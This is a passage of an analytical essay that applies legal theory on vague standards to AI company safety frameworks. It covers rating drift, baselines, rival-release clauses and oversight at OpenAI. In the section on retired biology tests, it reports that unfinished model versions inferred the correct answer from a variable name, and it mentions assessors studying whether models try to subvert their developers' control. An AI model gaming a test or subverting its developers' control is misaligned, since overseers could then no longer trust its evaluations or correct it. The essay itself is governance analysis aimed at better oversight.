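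The opinion also required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, although the agency could use cautious assumptions in its estimates. OSHA had previously treated uncertainty about low doses as a reason to regulate. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three others, objected that the requirement had no basis in the statute and made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

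OSHA's *Identification, Classification and Regulation of Potential Occupational Carcinogens; Conforming Deletions* (January 1981) removed provisions from the agency's cancer policy so that it would consider the significance of a risk and all the relevant evidence. In later rules, OSHA treated a one in a thousand risk of death over a 45-year working life as clearly significant. In 1987 it reissued the limit of 1 part per million, this time with a risk assessment. It estimated that a working life at the new limit would still cause about 10 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, ten times the risk it treated as clearly significant. OSHA did not set a lower limit because of what industry could feasibly achieve.

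Only three of the nine justices had joined the part of the opinion with the illustrations, and Stevens had hedged them with "might well". The one-in-a-thousand figure became a working threshold because OSHA kept using it. It has lasted better than the tests in the burglary and drunk-driving cases, probably because OSHA estimates the same quantity each time: deaths over a working life at a stated exposure. A risk of one in a thousand is high enough to regulate, but the threshold still doesn't settle whether one in 20,000 is.

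### Is the vagueness useful?

Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that nobody can remove vagueness from law entirely, so drafters have to decide how much to accept. Even where drafters can replace a vague term with an exact cut-off, the cut-off can be arbitrary. Under a limit of four wrongly refused households, a program that wrongly refuses three counts as harmless, even if all three are families with newborn babies.

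In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, Waldron (2011) defends words such as "reasonable" against the charge that they give people no guidance. His main example is an Ohio law, at issue in a 1917 case, that required drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. A driver under that law has to think about fog, traffic and children near the road, whereas a driver under a fixed limit can watch the speedometer. Waldron sees this as respect for the driver's ability to reason. The main difficulty, which he acknowledges in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, is that a person's judgment of what is reasonable may not match that of the officials who enforce the law, so a developer who has thought hard about "reasonable safeguards" can still lose in court.

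Roy Sorensen has argued that vagueness has no function in law. As Lanius reconstructs it, the argument depends on separating vagueness from generality and from temporary uncertainty. A general word like "vehicle" is useful mainly because it covers many things, and an official can resolve temporary uncertainty by investigating. That leaves absolute borderline cases, which no investigation can resolve. Sorensen, an epistemicist, thinks these cases have a right answer that no one can know, so he sees no point in passing them to a judge, who is no better placed to find it. Worse, a judge who has to announce a verdict is asserting something he has no grounds to believe, which Sorensen regards as lying.

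Lanius replies that in a borderline case, the judge doesn't only report what the law already is but also helps make it, and can do so sincerely by giving reasons. Following the philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson, Lanius says the question then changes from whether something is, say, a vehicle to whether it should count as one. A judge with the case in front of her can usually answer that better than a legislator could years before. Leaving the question to the judge also saves the legislator from spending time on cases that might never arise.

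This is a convincing answer to Sorensen, but the example they both discuss is less encouraging. In 1955 the Supreme Court ordered states to desegregate their schools "with all deliberate speed". Lanius is right that the Court chose the phrase to leave room for discretion, but many Southern school districts used that discretion to delay for more than a decade. Delegating a decision through a vague word works only if the people who then make the decision share the aims of those who delegated it.

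### When a detailed rule is worth its cost

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares the costs of two kinds of law. He defines a rule as a law whose content officials work out before people act, such as a speed limit, and a standard as one whose content they work out afterwards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. (His "standard" is a kind of law, not the degree that something must reach to count as high.) Rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply.

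Suppose a detailed rule on housing software costs $400,000 to research and write, and each review under it costs $2,000. A one-sentence standard costs $40,000 to write, but each review costs $20,000 because the panel has to start from first principles. With n reviews, the rule is cheaper when:

400,000 + 2,000n < 40,000 + 20,000n

Writing the rule is worth the expense only if it will be used for more than 20 reviews. A national regulator with a thousand vendors should therefore write it. A city office with five reviews a year would need over four years to recover the expense, and would never recover it if the technology changed so fast that the rule needed replacing every two years.

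Kaplow also counts the costs to people who have to obey the law. A vendor can look up a rule but may have to pay a lawyer to predict how officials will apply a standard, and a vendor who doesn't get advice may misjudge it. He treats the choice between a rule and a standard as separate from how complex the law is. A rule can be a single number or a hundred pages, so it is unfair to compare a crude rule with a subtle standard and attribute the difference to one being a rule and the other a standard.

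On this analysis, AI companies have a respectable reason to use phrases such as "sufficiently minimize", because they release only a few frontier models a year, each different from the last, and their frameworks go out of date quickly. But the argument is weaker when a single wrong judgment could be catastrophic, because the effort saved on drafting is tiny compared with the possible loss. It also leaves out a benefit that courts get from standards but companies may not. When a court's decision binds later courts, the first judge to apply a standard does some of the work of writing a rule, so the next case takes less work to decide.

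### A company as its own court

Congress wrote the clause in *Johnson*, prosecutors and defendants argued for opposite readings, and judges with no stake in the outcome published their reasons. When the justices changed their minds, they had to overrule *James* and *Sykes* by name. With a company framework, the same leadership usually writes the text, interprets it, bears the burden of a high rating and can amend the text if it dislikes the result. Nobody with an opposing interest has a right to be heard. The company isn't bound by its earlier decisions, so it could change its test as often as the justices did between 2007 and 2011 without outsiders noticing.

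Wittgenstein remarked that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it, so nobody can follow a rule privately. A company differs from a private individual because its staff can correct each other. But they share an employer, a release schedule and much of their training, so their interpretations of a rule are more likely to shift in the same direction than those of a prosecutor and a defence lawyer.

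Courts also have disadvantages. After *James*, the justices took eight years to abandon the clause, and people went to prison under it in the meantime. A company can repair an unworkable definition in a week, and its engineers understand its models better than any judge would. Speed and expertise are good reasons to let the company make the first decision, but weaker reasons to let it make the final one, because it could just as quickly remove a definition that works but has become inconvenient.

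California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't. A judge might therefore have to decide whether a company's safeguards were "sufficient" under its own policy. That possibility also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague words like "sufficient", because they make the company's commitments harder to break.

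## Keeping a standard the same from one review to the next

If a judge has to decide whether an AI company's safeguards were "sufficient", the company may argue that it accepted similar safeguards for an earlier model. The comparison is useful only if the company applied the same standard both times. One way to check is to assess each model by both the old standard and the new one.

### Two systems, two standards

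Suppose the housing office's reviewers counted a program as high-risk in 2024 if it wrongly refused at least four households a year, and now use eight without having noticed the change. The 2024 program wrongly refused six households, and the 2026 program wrongly refuses five.

| Program | By the 2024 standard (4 or more) | By the 2026 standard (8 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 program (6 households) | High-risk | Not high-risk |
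| 2026 program (5 households) | High-risk | Not high-risk |

The office's files contain only the top-left and bottom-right verdicts, which together look like an improvement. The test supplies the other two. If the verdicts within a row differ, the standard has changed, because the program is the same. If the verdicts within a column differ, the programs differ in a way that matters under that standard. Here the verdicts differ only within rows, so the new program got a better rating because the reviewers' standard changed.

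Other numbers give other patterns. In the next table, the 2024 program still wrongly refuses six households and the 2024 standard is still four.

| Refusals by the 2026 program | 2026 standard | Old program, new standard | New program, old standard | Verdicts on file | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | High-risk | Not high-risk | High-risk, then not | The program |
| 5 | 8 | Not high-risk | High-risk | High-risk, then not | The standard |
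| 3 | 8 | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | High-risk, then not | Both, and either was enough |
| 10 | 8 | Not high-risk | High-risk | High-risk both times | Both, in opposite directions |

The last case is the easiest to miss because the files show the same verdict for both reviews, even though the program has become more harmful and the reviewers have become more lenient.

The test detects a change only if it uses systems near the boundary. If both programs wrongly refused 20 households, all four verdicts would be "high-risk" and the test would miss the shift from four to eight. The office should keep a set of borderline files, for example ten that the 2024 panel flagged and ten that it cleared. Current reviewers would judge all 20 without seeing the dates or the original verdicts. People are inconsistent, so some verdicts will change in each direction. But if the reviewers cleared eight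 of the flagged programs and flagged none of the cleared ones, the pattern would be unlikely to be chance. If changes were equally likely in either direction, all eight would be toward leniency only once in 256 times.

Judging the new program by the old standard is hardest when the standard was never a number. Current reviewers can't recover the 2024 reading of "high-risk" by rereading the rule, because their reading may have changed, and so may that of former reviewers. A better method is to have people rank the new program among the 2024 files by how harmful it is, without calling anything high-risk. If it ranks among the programs the old panel flagged, that panel would probably have flagged it too. The experiments on blood cells and hip fractures suggest this could work because telling cases apart is a separate skill from deciding where to set the threshold.

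All this requires the office to keep more than the verdicts. It needs the text of the rule, a working copy of the old program or at least its raw output, the tests and scoring method, and the panel's reasons. Reviewers must also judge the old program on the evidence available in 2024, or a new verdict might only reflect something learned since. It helps if the panel recorded how likely it thought serious harm was. If it flagged a program at a 30% chance in 2024 and cleared a similar one at 30% in 2026, it may have changed how much evidence it requires to flag a program, but not what it means by "serious harm".

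### A partial version at OpenAI

OpenAI came close to running this check on its biology evaluations in September 2026. It was replacing two of the tests it used to look for Critical capabilities, and it reported results on them one last time for both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also ran both models on new tests. The table gives scores on two of the new tests, using the higher score where OpenAI tested two versions of Astra.

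| Test | Status | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the protein that binds to a target | Retired | 30% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins | Retired | 90% | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| Predicting how changes to a protein affect its function | New | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which animals' cells a virus can enter | New | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

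Neither model reached the threshold on any of these tests, so Astra would not have been rated Critical on the old ones either. But Astra looks weaker than its predecessor on the old tests and stronger on the new ones. Someone who saw the two models' scores on only the old tests or only the new ones would misjudge how much the choice of test matters.

OpenAI had good reasons to retire the old tests. On the protein test, some unfinished versions of its models inferred from a variable's name that only one of the five candidates was right. The DNA test graded designs by another program's predictions instead of laboratory results, so a model could score well by copying that program's mistakes.

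The comparison still provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's judgement has drifted. Every score was well short of its threshold, so a moderate change in any threshold would not have changed the verdicts. OpenAI also describes the thresholds on the new tests as preliminary, and set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A test score is only evidence for a rating, so to check the rating itself, the Safety Advisory Group would have to judge an old model's complete file again.

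Rerunning an old model is much more reliable than copying its score from an old report. OpenAI warns that scores in earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest ones, because its graders, datasets and policies change. For example, a change in how it scores ExploitBench, the test based on known software flaws, raised results slightly. But even when OpenAI reruns an earlier model, it may use a later version than the one it launched. A company that wants to detect drift should keep an exact copy of the version of each model that reviewers rated.

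### Fixed and moving baselines

Many levels depend on an increase, such as how much a model adds to a novice's chance of making a weapon. The baseline for measuring that increase can stay fixed at a particular date or move as new models come out.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 novices succeeds with the tools of 2021, and each year's best model lets one more in 1,000 succeed. A model reaches the level if it lets at least three more in 1,000 succeed than the baseline does. The third model reaches the level if the baseline stays at the 2021 tools. But if the baseline is always the previous year's best model, each new model adds only one success per 1,000. No model would then ever reach the level, even though 11 in 1,000 novices would succeed after ten years.

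A fixed baseline therefore shows how much danger has built up, while a moving one better shows what a decision about a single model can achieve. If the ninth model stays on the market, withholding the tenth prevents at most one success in 1,000. A fixed baseline also gets harder to measure against over time, because fewer people remember how to work without AI and researchers have to reconstruct the old conditions.

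OpenAI uses fixed dates to define its levels. For biology, the baseline is the tools available in 2021. To count as High for self-improvement, a model must help each of OpenAI's researchers as much as a mid-career engineer working as an assistant would, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline".

That baseline has recently produced different ratings for different models. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High. It reported that Astra solved 32 (78%) of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's experienced researchers hours or days to fix, which was below the indicative threshold. Two months later, the company launched two more models together. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

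So the 2024 baseline can still distinguish between two models launched on the same day, but its meaning is becoming less clear. Researchers hired in 2026 have no 2024 output at OpenAI to compare with. If a team now finishes twice as many experiments as it did in 2024, some of the gain may come from extra chips or staff. A debugging test avoids these problems by measuring particular tasks, but it doesn't measure the effect on researchers' work as a whole. If debugging takes 10% of their time, a model that did all of it instantly would raise their output by only about 11%.

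Outsiders also can't tell from the ratings whether the models improved between September and November or OpenAI's standard fell. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) at least separates the tests used to assess High from "additional informational assessments", so outsiders know which tests to look at. Running GPT-6 Astra on November's tests and GPT-6.2 Astra on September's would help show which explanation is right.

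OpenAI had little reason to resist rating GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement. Its framework requires strong security controls at that level, and the model already needed them because of its High rating in biology. A Critical rating would be much more disruptive, since it could halt development. One way for a model to be rated Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a jump as large as the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that equivalent progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

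A baseline that moved each year would be nearly useless here. If progress sped up by 50% every year, after four years it would be more than five times as fast as in 2024 (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1), but it would never be five times as fast as the year before. The fixed baseline is hard to apply for a different reason. Someone has to decide whether a jump between two recent models is as large as the one from o1 to o3, and many of the tests that could have measured both jumps are now too easy.

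### When a rival releases first

Under OpenAI's framework, a model's level doesn't depend on what competitors do, but the safeguards it needs may. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

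Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's clause as a willingness to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower, because a similar model from a rival with strong safeguards wouldn't trigger it. OpenAI would still have to meet the clause's conditions, which it also listed when it announced the policy.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less when attackers have an alternative. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would prevent 100 expected deaths a year if no other model were as capable. Once a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, most attackers can use that one, and OpenAI's safeguards might prevent only two expected deaths a year. They would still obstruct just as many honest biologists and security researchers, some of whom might move to the less careful company.

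But every company can reason this way. If ten developers each relax their safeguards and each adds 2% to the overall risk, each may decide that its own contribution isn't meaningful, yet the total rises by 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). This is the sorites argument with companies in place of models. The rule that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival helps only a little. If the rival blocks 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could comply by blocking 25%. The clause also doesn't specify when OpenAI would restore its old safeguards if the rival improved.

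A less conspicuous provision may matter more. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how other developers protect comparable models. OpenAI doesn't require a public announcement when the group takes this into account. The group could therefore accept slightly weaker safeguards each time a rival released a model, without anyone deciding to use the more conspicuous clause.

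Anthropic's May 2025 policy contained a similar exception. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Yet its first definition of ASL-3 had compared models with search engines and textbooks, a baseline that rival models don't affect. A company can reasonably use one baseline to describe the danger and another to choose its response, provided it reports both. A government would learn much more from a statement such as "this model makes novices five times as likely to succeed as in 2021, and 10% more likely than a rival's model does" than from either number alone.

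### Comparing with the last model fully assessed

Companies release new versions too often to assess each one in full, so they need a rule for when a full assessment is due. Suppose each version is 30% more capable than the one before, and a company does a full assessment after a fourfold increase. If it compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, the sixth version after that one will qualify (1.3^6 ≈ 4.8) and become the new reference, but if it compares each version only with the previous one, it will never do another full assessment.

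Anthropic's May 2025 policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last model to undergo one. Effective compute takes account of better training methods as well as raw computing power. Six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. Six months is a crude measure of progress, but it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the model has improved.

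A fourfold increase may be too much to allow if the last model was already close to a dangerous level. A model at 30% of a threshold could become 3.9 times as capable, ending up 17% over the threshold, without qualifying for a full assessment. Reducing the permitted increase as models approach the threshold would fix this.

OpenAI's framework is less definite about what to compare. It covers "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The word "unexpectedly" is a poor choice, because ten updates with a predicted 10% improvement each would make a model about 2.6 times as capable without any unexpected increase. According to a footnote, models fine-tuned from one below High will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. It isn't clear whether the tenth update in a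 chain should be compared with the ninth or with the model OpenAI originally assessed.

These provisions are only examples of a broader OpenAI rule, which covers any update that could plausibly reach a level whose risks the company hasn't already addressed. Staff who applied the rule conscientiously would catch the tenth update, but those who compared it only with the ninth might see no reason to ask whether the rule applied.

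Cumulative triggers ensure that someone reassesses the model, but the reviewer's standard may have drifted too. Reviewers could address both problems by rejudging a few old files at each full assessment.

### Who can notice drift

Change logs record revisions but not drift, though they can help with the two-by-two test by showing which evidence needs redoing. For example, the log for the GPT-6 Astra card gives the dates when OpenAI corrected some health scores, removed a chart comparing models and updated its alignment tests. It also points to an appendix with Astra's results on the updated tests.

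In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). When OpenAI publishes it, the company could also rate its last few models under both the old and new versions and explain the ratings. Readers could then see what the revision changed without inventing hypothetical models.

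Employees may be the first to notice that colleagues are using "High" differently. They can ask for summaries of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and report suspected violations. Members of the group serve one-year terms, which the company's leaders can renew. New members may question a standard that others are used to, but they may have learned what "High" means from the most recent cases.

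The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes assessments in which outsiders use their own methods to check whether a developer's safety conclusions hold up. OpenAI likewise values outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation". But if outsiders rate a model High and the company doesn't, it can be hard to tell whether the outsiders' tests found something new or their standard is stricter. They could find out by also rating an older model that the company has already rated.

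According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but there is much less reason to delay publishing a finding that reviewers have become more lenient.

### Assessors inside the company

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment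 evaluations.

OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. These subjects are valuable, but they don't include whether OpenAI applies "High" and "Critical" consistently. Six weeks or four months is also too short to see a standard change between yearly reviews, although the assessors could look for past changes if OpenAI gave them old files.

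Their publication rights matter for the same reason. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An unwritten standard exists mostly in such conversations. If a reviewer told Apollo that a score of 60% "would have worried us last year", Apollo might be unable to publish the remark. But it could report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

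Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Many safety researchers share that view, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For detecting drift, broad access matters less than access to old models, old files and the reasons behind old verdicts.

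### Who can correct it

Noticing drift doesn't bring the power to reverse it, as OpenAI's arrangements illustrate.

| Who | What they can compare | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Old files and recent ones | Change its recommendation |
| Other employees | Summaries of results and recommendations | Report a concern |
| Embedded assessors | Internal records within an agreed scope | Publish findings, subject to redactions |
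| Outside readers | System cards and change logs | Criticise the company |
| Chief executive or a delegate | Everything above | Make the final decision |
| The board's safety committee | Any report it requests | Review a decision |
| The full board | The committee's findings | Reverse a decision |

The chief executive or a delegate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. If the standard drifts by accident, a leader who learns of it can order the reviewers back to the old one. But a leader may be less willing to do so if the new standard helps keep a release on schedule. Under the framework, only the board can then overrule the leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, so it could commission the two-by-two test itself, preferably from people who had no part in either verdict.
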